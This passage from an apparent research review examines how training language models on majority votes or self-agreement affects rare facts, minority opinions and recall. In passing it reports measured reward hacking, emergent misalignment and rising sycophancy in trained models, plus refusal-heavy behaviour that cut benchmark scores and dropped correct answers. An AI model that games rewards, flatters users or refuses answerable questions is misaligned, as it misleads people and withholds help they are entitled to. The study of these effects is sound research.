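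Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half get a low one, and a flaw appears in 60% of the high-scoring responses and 20% of the low-scoring ones. A single response then shows the flaw 40% of the time. If we draw three responses and select the one with the highest score, the chance of having at least one high-scoring response is 7/8, so the selected response shows the flaw 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55% of the time. If we swap the two rates, selection lowers the rate of the flaw from 40% to 25%.

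We can apply this to factual questions by treating a wrong answer as the flaw and an answer's probability under the model as the score. In its simplest form, the conditional view is then that choosing the most probable answer increases errors if the model's more probable answers are more likely to be wrong, and reduces errors if they are more likely to be right.

In the experiments, though, selection explained little of the drop in reward hacking. The score was usually almost unrelated to the flaw, and training on a single response worked about as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani then trained four of the models on one response per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. This reduced reward hacking by 7 points and emergent misalignment by 1 point, roughly as much as several of the more elaborate methods. They conclude that most of the improvement comes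 from training on the model's own outputs, which differ from its usual distribution.

Self-training didn't explain the rise in sycophancy. It lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five methods that choose, revise or score responses raised it by 4 to 8 points. With only 20 matched runs, just one of these methods differed significantly from self-training.

The sycophancy result fits poorly with the conditional view. Always taking the most probable token favours a model's typical behaviour, and these models typically agreed with the user. If training strengthened the most stable behaviour, training them on text they generated this way should have made them more sycophantic. Studies of majority voting would benefit from the same comparison, because some effects that researchers attribute to the vote may come from training on the model's own text.

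### Predictions for rare facts and minority opinions

The three views make different predictions:

| Question | Silencing view | Cancellation view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What best predicts whether a rare fact stays accessible? | How hard or obscure the question is | Whether the errors in a batch push the model in a shared direction | Whether the correct answer already leads on that question |
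| What happens to accuracy on obscure facts? | It tends to fall | It holds steady or rises, if the errors are unrelated | It rises where leading answers are mostly right and falls where they are mostly wrong |
| What happens to an opinion that appears in 40% of samples? | It fades | It changes little, unless the votes on many questions lean the same way | It fades if another opinion consistently leads |

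For facts, researchers could test the conditional view by recording the leading answer to each question before training. The view predicts that correct answers that started in first place will become easier to draw out, including obscure ones with small shares, and that those that started second will become harder to draw out. If the cancellation view is right, the original ranking should predict much less, because most of the change in each answer comes from other questions.

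The theorem may describe isolated facts better than mathematics. Training on other questions does little to correct a model's answer about an obscure date, so the answer it gave most often at the start is more likely to remain the most common. A general collapse like the one that ended with 0 could still displace that answer.

When a model's confidence in its factual answers matches how often they are correct, reinforcing its most common answer does some good. Matters of opinion have no correct answer for confidence to match, so the vote favours whichever opinion the model already gives most often.

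The opinion a model gives most often need not be the one most people hold. Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy, but the model supports it in only 45% of its samples and opposes it in the other 55%. On the conditional view, voting will drive the model towards opposing the policy, and the opinion most people hold will disappear. The same result follows from the silencing view if "minority" means a minority of the model's samples, but not if it means a minority of people. Any test therefore has to measure the model's starting opinions as well as the public's.

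The sycophancy results also suggest that if the model's stable behaviour is agreeing with the user, consistency training could strengthen that habit instead of any particular opinion. The model might then support a minority view whenever a user states it first, but never offer it in response to an open question.

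## Whether the most frequent answer is wrong on rare facts

If voting strengthens a model's most frequent answer, its effect on rare knowledge depends on how often that answer is wrong. The silencing view assumes that the answer is usually wrong on obscure questions, while the conditional view leaves this open. Researchers have measured in some detail how well models recall facts of different rarity. But low accuracy doesn't show that the most frequent answer is usually wrong, because a model that seldom gives the right answer may still give it more often than any other.

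### How recall falls with rarity

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in a model's training text that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

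Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the number of documents probably affects recall directly.

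*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On PopQA, the paper's set of 14,000 questions, GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly. Greater size helped mainly with questions about popular subjects.

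In the tests by Kandpal and colleagues, the models always picked the most probable next token. For a short answer, this usually gives the same result as taking the most frequent answer among many samples. So BLOOM's most frequent answer was probably wrong about three times in four on facts with about ten relevant documents.

### Newer models

This limit has since moved as models have grown. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of ten models from four families, reports that larger models can recall less-cited academic papers, but that each further step into the long tail takes a disproportionate increase in capacity.

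Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, again taking the most probable tokens. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the tiers and scored 67.4% on the sixth. The best models scored 22–28% on the seventh, where many questions concern little-known computer scientists.

Scores on the seventh tier are low partly by design, because it collects the questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge. Even when a model knows a rare fact, a vote might not select it, because "I don't know" could be the most common response.

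Calderon and colleagues distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall, and their figures bear more directly on voting. For each fact, they asked four questions, including two that asked for it in reverse, and drew eight answers to each question. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to every question were correct. If a fact passes this test, the correct answer to each question would also win a vote.

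Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without extra reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying the two rates shows that it recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones.

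Extra reasoning raised recall of the rare facts the model had stored by about 20 points, compared with 11 for the popular ones. This brings the overall figures to roughly 79% for rare facts and 95% for popular ones. The most frequent answer is right at least this often, since a correct answer can win a vote with less than half the samples. So for a leading model and facts that appear in Wikipedia, the most frequent answer is usually right even when the fact is rare.

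Most voting experiments use far smaller models. In the Gemma3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to store 23% of the facts, and the 1-billion-parameter model 85%. When a model hasn't stored a fact, its most frequent answer is nearly always wrong, but it also has little correct knowledge for a vote to suppress. The facts at risk are those for which a model sometimes gives the correct answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

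### When more votes help

The Condorcet jury theorem applies to voters who choose independently between two answers, each with the same chance of being right. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if that chance is above one half, and less likely if it is below. When each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters, 25% with 11 and about 2% with 101.

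Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent. Real jurors influence one another, which limits how far the theorem applies to courts and elections, but separate samples from a model with fixed weights are independent, so it fits them well.

Most factual questions have more than two possible answers, which can make the correct answer about a rare fact considerably more likely to win a vote. The table shows how a correct answer would do in a vote of 101 samples under three assumed distributions.

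| Distribution of the model's answers | Share of correct answers | Share of the commonest wrong answer | Chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 40% | 60% | about 2% |
| One popular wrong answer at 30%, ten others at 5% each | 20% | 30% | about 7% |
| Sixteen wrong answers at 5% each | 20% | 5% | over 98% |

A single sample is equally likely to be correct in the last two rows, but voting almost always suppresses the correct answer in one and almost always promotes it in the other. To predict how voting will affect rare facts, we therefore need to know whether the model's wrong answers match each other, as well as its average accuracy.

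### Scattered and concentrated errors

Whether the most frequent answer is wrong probably depends a great deal on the type of question. Li estimates that a founding year has about 500 plausible values. Suppose a model has only a vague idea of when a bridge opened and spreads most of its guesses over 20 years. Even a weak memory of the correct year could then win the vote. Wrong guesses can't spread out this way when a question has few possible answers. Mallen and colleagues found that models often give the most common answer for a whole category, such as "red" when asked for a colour. If the correct colour is rarer, it competes with a single strong default. The model would also make the same mistake on many colour questions, so the errors wouldn't cancel out in a batch.

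Confusion with something better known should concentrate errors too. If a famous bridge with a similar name opened in 1931, the model's wrong answers would repeat that year instead of scattering. Li cites a 2025 result, the Law of Knowledge Overshadowing, which holds that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual training, reports a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the model's answers became wrong after training because familiar background knowledge led the response away from the fact in question.

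Li's comparison of different models is some evidence that strong shared confusions are uncommon. Li calculated how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer about a rare fact, and the rate was below 10% for every pair of consecutive GPT-5 releases. If most wrong answers came from a famous namesake or a widespread error in the training text, these models should have agreed on wrong answers more often.

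The result has two weaknesses as evidence about voting. Li removed 59 questions about researchers who share a name with another researcher, where confusion is likely. Each model also gave only one answer per question, so the comparison can't show whether repeated samples from the same model would spread across different answers. A model could consistently make a mistake that no other model makes, and voting would still reward it. The 1,000 answers per question that Gekhman and colleagues collected could help test this, if someone counted how often a correct answer lost to a single repeated mistake and how often it did not.

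Common misconceptions are a clearer case of errors concentrating on one answer, though they mostly concern well-known subjects. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, argue that agreement among a model's answers may not reflect what it knows. They asked the model to judge whether each answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false beliefs, training on these judgments worked better than training on agreement. However, they had first taught the model to judge answers using other questions with known correct answers, so some of the advantage came from outside information.

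On present evidence, a model's wrong answers about rare facts sometimes concentrate on one answer and sometimes scatter across many. They seem most likely to concentrate when a question has few plausible answers or a well-known alternative, and to scatter when the model is guessing at a date or a name.

### Training models to agree with themselves about facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used self-agreement as a reward for factual writing. They had a model write several short biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and the original model answered that question 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the 20 answers that matched the most common one. They averaged the claim scores for each biography and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two biographies.

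Unlike a majority vote, this reward ignores whether the claim in the biography matches the most common answer. If we applied it to texts about the bridge, a text that gave 1931 and a text that gave 1913 would both score 0.5 for the year, since half the answers fall in the largest group either way. A text that mentioned only the architect, on whom 90% of the answers agree, would score 0.9. Adding the year would reduce its average to 0.7, even if the year was right. The method thus rewards the model for leaving the date out, but not for replacing 1913 with 1931.

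*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) presents ACPO, a method that compares whole responses. ACPO draws 30 responses to a question, treats each sentence as a fact and groups sentences with similar meanings. A response gains a point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses a point for each sentence that is alone in its group. The model then learns to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

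ACPO penalizes minority answers much less than a vote does. With the ten samples in the bridge example, both 1931 and 1913 would earn points, and only the two stray years would lose points. The software might also group sentences with different years together, because they are otherwise so similar.

The table shows how the number of correct and incorrect claims in an average response changed. LongFact is a benchmark of questions that call for detailed answers on many topics. The ACPO figures are approximate because they are the average number of claims multiplied by the average share that were correct.

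| Method, model and task | Correct claims, before and after | Wrong claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 |
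| ACPO, Phi-3, biographies | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |
| ACPO, Phi-3, LongFact | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| ACPO, Llama-3, biographies | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| ACPO, Llama-3, LongFact | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |

In every row but one, training on self-agreement either reduced both correct and wrong claims or increased both. Accuracy improved because wrong claims fell faster than correct ones, or grew more slowly. The exception was the chat version of Llama-2, whose biographies contained more correct claims (20.9, up from 19.0) and fewer wrong ones (4.8, down from 6.4) after training by Tian and colleagues.

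Tian and colleagues got better results for the base models when they scored claims against Wikipedia instead of the model's own answers. With Wikipedia, correct claims in biographies rose to 14.8 for Llama-1 and 17.1 for Llama-2, while wrong claims still fell steeply. The models could therefore have kept some of the correct claims they lost under self-agreement.

Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter test of agreement when they trained Phi-3 with ACPO, requiring three matching sentences instead of two. The average biography shrank from 67 claims to 49, and the share of correct claims fell slightly, from 51.8% to 50.4%. A second round of training made the model's responses more consistent but less accurate, with 48.2% of claims correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to its training questions.

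Confidence rewards have had milder effects. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with Intuitor, the self-certainty method, as a baseline for their own method. On LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers based on Wikipedia, the share of correct claims rose from 53.2% to 58.0%, while recall, which measures how much correct information the answers contain, barely changed (50.3% to 50.5%). Recall also changed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. These results are much better than the collapses Rahman and colleagues saw with the same reward in maths and science, and they give no sign that factual knowledge became harder to draw out. Still, an average over many subjects could hide a loss on the obscure ones.

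### Becoming more accurate by saying less

*Precision* is the share of a model's claims that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the relevant facts that it provides. Suppose a model makes eight correct claims and eight wrong ones about an obscure bridge. If training leads it to make only three claims, all correct, its precision rises from 50% to 100%, but its recall falls because it no longer provides five of the true facts. Measuring only precision would miss this loss.

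The strongest reward for truthfulness that Li and colleagues tested was the average score from a model trained on claims checked against Wikipedia. When this was the only factual reward, precision on LongWiki rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Adding a reward for covering a checklist of verified facts prevented the fall in recall but reduced precision somewhat.

Rewarding a model for refusing can have the same result. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model therefore gets a higher average reward by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below 10%, as it often will be for obscure facts.

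Their Qwen3-4B model learned more or less this policy. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general trivia, correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, where the model knew very little to begin with, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but so did correct answers, from 2.7% to 1.8%. A second model, MiMo-7B, improved slightly on SimpleQA, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Fan and colleagues report a larger loss with KnowRL, another method that rewards a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge. Qwen3-4B lost about a sixth of its correct answers on TriviaQA, more than a third on PopQA and five-sixths on SimpleQA. These truthfulness rewards all use outside checks rather than a majority vote, but the results show that training can remove obscure facts from a model's answers without replacing them with false ones.

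Precision can also hide gaps that exist before any such training. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in the database Wikidata. From the most popular group to the least, GPT-5.4's precision fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.7%, but its recall fell from 38.7% to 24.2%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell more, from 63.0% to 51.2%, and its recall fell from 36.2% to 26.4%.

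Some rare facts have several documented accounts, so a model can give a correct answer and still leave out an important account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on such facts. The three strongest almost always recalled at least one account, but even the best model recalled all of them only 52% of the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged about 5%, and extra deliberation sometimes made them drop the less prominent account. A majority vote would reward one account and penalise the others, even though all have support.

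### Rewards and recall by popularity

None of the training studies above shows whether majority votes harm rare facts in particular. Researchers would need to train a model on votes and compare its recall of popular and obscure subjects before and after. Tian and colleagues tested only biographies of well-known people and answers about common medical conditions, and the ACPO and Intuitor results don't separate popular subjects from obscure ones.

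Fan and colleagues come closest, although their reward isn't based on the model's own answers. Their method, CorVer, counts how often the subject and object of each sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence gets −0.2 if the pair never appears together, −0.1 if it does one to four times, 0 for five to 19 times, and +0.1 for 20 or more. The model also receives a gold reward for the correct final answer.

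Frequency in Wikipedia is a reasonable but imperfect guide to truth. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those in the most frequent group were correct, compared with 24% of those whose subject and object never appeared together. CorVer penalises sentences in that last group for being rare, even though about a quarter of them are true.

Even so, training improved recall at every level of popularity. The table shows the average gain on PopQA across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

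| Popularity of the subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | +7.0 |
| Second quarter | +5.2 |
| Third quarter | +7.6 |
| Most popular quarter | +12.3 |

Recall rose for both popular and obscure subjects, but it rose more for the popular ones, so the gap between them widened. Recommendations had a similar effect on the retailer's niche products. Here, though, the gold reward may have protected the rare facts, because the model received it for any correct answer, however rarely the fact appeared in Wikipedia.

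To separate the effects of the two rewards, Fan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without the gold reward. Its score rose from 18.5% to 21.1% on PopQA and from 36.4% to 39.8% on TruthfulQA, about as much as with the gold reward alone. Evidently, rewarding frequency can improve factual answers without any check of correctness, even on questions that invite misconceptions. But the frequencies came from Wikipedia, which can contradict a model's mistakes in a way that the model's own samples can't, and the researchers don't break down these results by subject popularity. PopQA records that popularity, so repeating the comparison with majority votes instead of Wikipedia counts would show how self-rewards affect answers about rare subjects.

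## Whether rare knowledge is lost or only harder to draw out

If a model trained on majority votes scored lower on PopQA's obscure questions, training might have erased the facts from its weights, or the model might still store them but rarely give them as answers. Further training or a better-worded question can bring back a fact the model still stores, but developers would have to teach it a lost fact again.

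If a model doesn't give an answer in any of a set of samples, that is only weak evidence that it has lost the fact. When none of n samples contains the answer, the chance of the answer appearing in each sample could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the chance were any higher, more than 95% of such sets would contain the answer at least once.

| Samples without the answer | Highest probability the answer could plausibly still have |
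|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the bridge example, five rounds of idealised voting cut the probability of the correct year, 1913, to 0.4%. At that level, 128 samples would miss it about 60% of the time, but 1,000 samples would almost certainly include it. After ten rounds, its probability would be about 0.003%, and a researcher would need about 110,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

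### What correct rewards can bring back

*Beyond Reasoning* provides the best evidence that training can make rarely given answers common. Its researchers used GRPO to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. Each question came up eight times in training, with five answers sampled each time, and a larger model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers removed test questions about the same facts as training questions, so the models couldn't improve just by memorising answers.

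| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Across all twelve results, the average relative gain in accuracy was 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA. The models rarely got SimpleQA questions right to begin with, so the gold reward had few correct answers to strengthen.

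Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the training questions raised the three models' PopQA scores to 29.5%, 25.7% and 22.1%, nearly as high as reinforcement learning did. PopQA builds its questions from a small set of templates, so both methods may have partly taught the models what kind of answer each template calls for. On Natural Questions, however, fine-tuning helped far less than reinforcement learning.

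Some of the improvement also seems to come from answers becoming easier to mark. Human reviewers checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, taken from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, while the judge model accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted an answer that the reviewers rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and 5 from after. The sample is small, but if those error rates hold generally, about half of the measured gain on these benchmarks is real.

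### Which answers came back

To find out which failures the training repaired, the researchers drew 128 samples from each untrained model on every test question it had got wrong. They counted the correct samples and sorted the questions into nine bins, from 0 correct samples to 65 or more. The *repair rate* is the share of questions in a bin that the trained model answered correctly when it always picked the most probable next token. On Natural Questions, the rate rose steeply with accessibility:

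| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13%, depending on the model |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

A model can give the correct answer in more than half of its samples and still get the question wrong when it chooses the most probable token at each step. Choosing tokens this way doesn't always produce the most probable answer, especially when the correct answer has several wordings.

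The bottom bin is the most interesting for rare knowledge. The models never trained on these test questions, so no reward directly strengthened their answers, and training on other facts must have made those answers easier to reach. The researchers conclude that the models had already stored some of these facts. That is plausible, but a trained model might also be better at guessing, and the judge may have rejected some correct answers among the 128 samples. Testing the models on events that happened after their training data ended would show how often they can answer such questions correctly without having stored the facts.

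Repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. With one or two tries, the trained models often did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed as the number of tries rose towards 256, which suggests that the untrained models could already produce most of these answers. Part of the narrowing is due to luck, since a model with 256 tries will sometimes guess correctly.

### Learning from answers the model almost never gives

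A model might learn most from questions it sometimes gets right. To test this, the researchers grouped the training questions by accessibility, trained on equal-sized samples from each group, and measured how much of the full improvement on test questions each sample produced.

| Training questions | Correct samples out of 128 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |
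| Partially accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Never answered correctly | 0 | 83% |

The questions with no correct samples made up about 18% of the original training data but were the most useful group. Training on a mixture of these and the partially accessible questions produced the full gain. The 83% refers to accuracy on separate test questions, not to the share of facts the models recovered after failing to produce them.

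At first, the models earned almost no reward on these questions, but their reward rose steadily throughout training. Suppose the correct answer to one of them has a probability of 1%. It would be missing from 128 samples about 28% of the time. A group of five samples would include it only 5% of the time, but over eight passes of five samples each, the chance of seeing it at least once is 33%, even if its probability stays the same. The gold reward produces no update when all five samples are wrong. When one is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, which strengthens the correct answer considerably.

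### What a vote would do with the same questions

Suppose that five samples on the bridge question contain 1931 three times, 1921 once and 1913 once. The majority vote gives each 1931 sample an advantage of +0.82 and the correct sample, 1913, an advantage of −1.22. In groups where 1913 doesn't appear, it also strengthens the most common wrong answer, unless all five samples agree.

Voting would also produce many wrong labels. In *Beyond Reasoning*, taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models improved their accuracy only marginally, and varying the number of answers from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference. Gekhman and colleagues found a similarly small gain with 1,000 answers. Across their three models, the most common answer was right 22.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% when the model always picked the most probable next token. On PopQA, a vote by the untrained models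 would therefore choose the wrong label for roughly three-quarters or more of the questions.

A gold reward can make a rare correct answer more likely, while a majority vote would reward a more common wrong answer. On the highly accessible questions, a large vote would usually choose the correct answer, so it would work almost as well as a gold reward. But that group produced only 31% of the gain from gold rewards. The most useful group was the one on which the vote would almost always be wrong. Voting would therefore miss much of that gain, and could also make the rare correct answers rarer.

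This argument combines two findings: gold rewards improve recall, and voting rarely finds the answers a model misses. The researchers never trained a model on votes, so the argument isn't an experimental result.

A vote might do less harm than the argument suggests. The gold reward improved answers to questions outside the training set, so part of what the models learned must apply across questions. A batch of votes could still teach some of this general skill if the errors from wrong votes don't share a direction, as Wilson and colleagues found in mathematics.

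The other reason comes from a comparison method in *Beyond Reasoning* that trained models to prefer the correct answer over their most frequent wrong one. This raised accuracy on PopQA by a point or less. Training against a common mistake had little effect, so training in its favour might have little effect too. However, the method used fixed pairs of answers, whereas voting uses the model's latest samples and can build on its earlier mistakes.

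### Whether a rewarded falsehood sticks

The closest experiment on rewarding false content used gold rewards. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to reason before answering questions about general trivia or about stories they had studied. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona but correctly named it as the highest mountain, the false location received the same reward as the rest of the response.

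The researchers turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them at several points in training. After receiving a reward for a false statement, a model chose that statement 4.8 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The effect was about as strong when the model had corrected the false statement in the same response. The models also became 7.2 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when every other option was false.

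The effect was strongest on questions with few correct responses, where GRPO gives each correct response a larger advantage. It persisted through a second pass over the data, and a small KL penalty reduced it by only half a point. Rewarding a wrong majority answer would presumably strengthen that answer in the same way, and this would happen often on obscure questions.

However, a model that picks a false statement from a list won't necessarily produce it unprompted. The researchers also measured the probability of the false statements themselves, which rose sharply after training with the reward. But the models' accuracy on separate test questions improved over two passes through the data. Some falsehoods can evidently become more probable without a general loss of knowledge, though these models were also learning from correct final answers.

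Even without a reward, repeatedly training a model on its own answers can also make its output much less varied, with no clear loss of knowledge. In each of five rounds, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and fine-tuned it on all its answers. The entropy of the answers it generated for training fell by 60%, but its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%.

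The narrowing came mostly from training twice on each answer, and partly from a sampling rule that excludes the least likely tokens. When the researchers trained once on samples from the full distribution, entropy stayed level, much as expected shares do in the proportional urn but not under a majority vote.

Sumit and colleagues tested different questions from the 3,000 used in training, so their result can't show what happened to rare answers to the training questions. Multiple-choice questions also list the correct answer among the options. A model could do well on them even if it no longer produced that answer in its own words, so the test is better at ruling out a broad loss of knowledge than at detecting answers that have become harder to draw out.

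### Ordinary tuning can hide facts too

Training that doesn't use a vote might also make knowledge harder to draw out. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, with *instruction-tuned* versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. They asked for the areas of 100 places, took 8 to 12 samples from each model, and counted how often at least one was within 5% of the true figure.

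| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 90% | 87% |

The loss was large in the two Gemma-3 models and small in the others, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause a large loss. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemma-2-27B is as large as Gemma-3-27B and lost little.

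Prompt format explains little of the gap between the base and tuned models. The base models completed a sentence such as "The area of X is", while the tuned ones answered in a chat. When both versions of Gemma-3-27B completed the same kinds of sentence, the base version's most common answer was right for 88% of places, compared with 58% for the tuned version.

These results show that some standard training makes correct answers much harder to draw out, but they are not evidence about majority votes in particular. Developers usually combine example answers with rewards based on human preferences or outside checks, and their methods vary by model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

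Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma-3-27B forgot facts, but 8 or 12 samples are too few to establish that. An answer that still had a 10% probability would be missing from 8 samples 43% of the time and from 12 samples 28% of the time.

Less varied output can also lower this measure without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model has no information about a lake's area and picks at random from ten figures, one of which is right. There is a 72% chance that at least one of its 12 samples will be correct. A tuned model that always repeats the same wrong figure will never be correct, even if it has lost no knowledge. Reduced variety can't fully explain Gemma-3-27B's lower score, since its most common answer also became less accurate, but it may exaggerate the loss.

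In the full competition that Khalil and Mourad entered, which covered six kinds of fact, their system drew 64 or more samples per question. Replacing the base weights with tuned ones lowered its score by about 8.5 points for each Gemma-3 model and by 1.6 for Mistral-Nemo, but did not lower it for Gemma-2-27B. The pattern therefore held with more samples, but even this test can't distinguish a very rare answer from a missing one.

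### Facts held inside the model but almost never given

A model's activations can reveal knowledge that its answers don't. Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored answers both with the model's output probabilities and with a classifier applied to its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if scores from its activations rank answers better than any score based on its outputs.

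The study found hidden knowledge in all three models. The internal measure was on average 40% higher than the best external one, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. The more specific correct answer, "Volvo Buses", didn't appear in 1,000 samples. The classifier nevertheless ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer. A majority vote would almost certainly have rewarded "BMW", even though the model contained information that pointed to the correct company.

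Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. Many answers were wrong because the model never produced the correct one, which the classifier would have chosen.

The classifier might have supplied the knowledge itself. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed those that overlapped with the test. Each training question came with a correct answer and a wrong answer, both produced by the model. Using only the model's own answers reduced the risk that the classifier would simply learn which answers the model considered likely.

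Chance is also unlikely to explain the 9% of questions on which the classifier ranked first a correct answer that the model had never sampled. On questions about who is married to whom, the models produced over 200 distinct answers per question on average. The share was still 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that the model had given no correct answer in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

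The missing correct answers came from a database, while the competing answers came from the model, so the classifier might be responding to some difference between the two sources. A useful control would be to add equally improbable wrong answers from the same database and check how often the classifier ranks them first.

Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only a model's behaviour. They treat a fact as stored if the model can complete it in its original context. When models optimised for reasoning were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that didn't seem to be stored. This suggests that reasoning helps a model reach stored information, though reasoning from related facts could explain some of the difference.

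### Telling burial from loss

Researchers could combine several tests to find out what happened to an answer that disappeared during training on votes:

| Test | Evidence that the fact is buried | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draw thousands of samples, including some at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common | The correct answer reappears | Some hits will be lucky guesses, and very rare answers may still be missing |
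| Restore the fact's original context, or offer several possible answers | The model completes or chooses the correct answer | The context or the options may give the answer away |
| Train a classifier on the model's activations | It ranks the correct answer above all plausible wrong ones | It may rely on cues unrelated to the fact |
| Briefly retrain the model on *other* facts with gold rewards | The missing answer returns without direct training | The model may only have become better at guessing |

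Success on any of these tests is better evidence than failure, because if the model still doesn't give the answer, the fact may be gone or the test may have been too weak to draw it out.

The tests also need two comparisons. Results from the model before training on votes would show which facts it already had, and questions about things it could never have learned, such as details of invented bridges, would show how often guessing alone succeeds.

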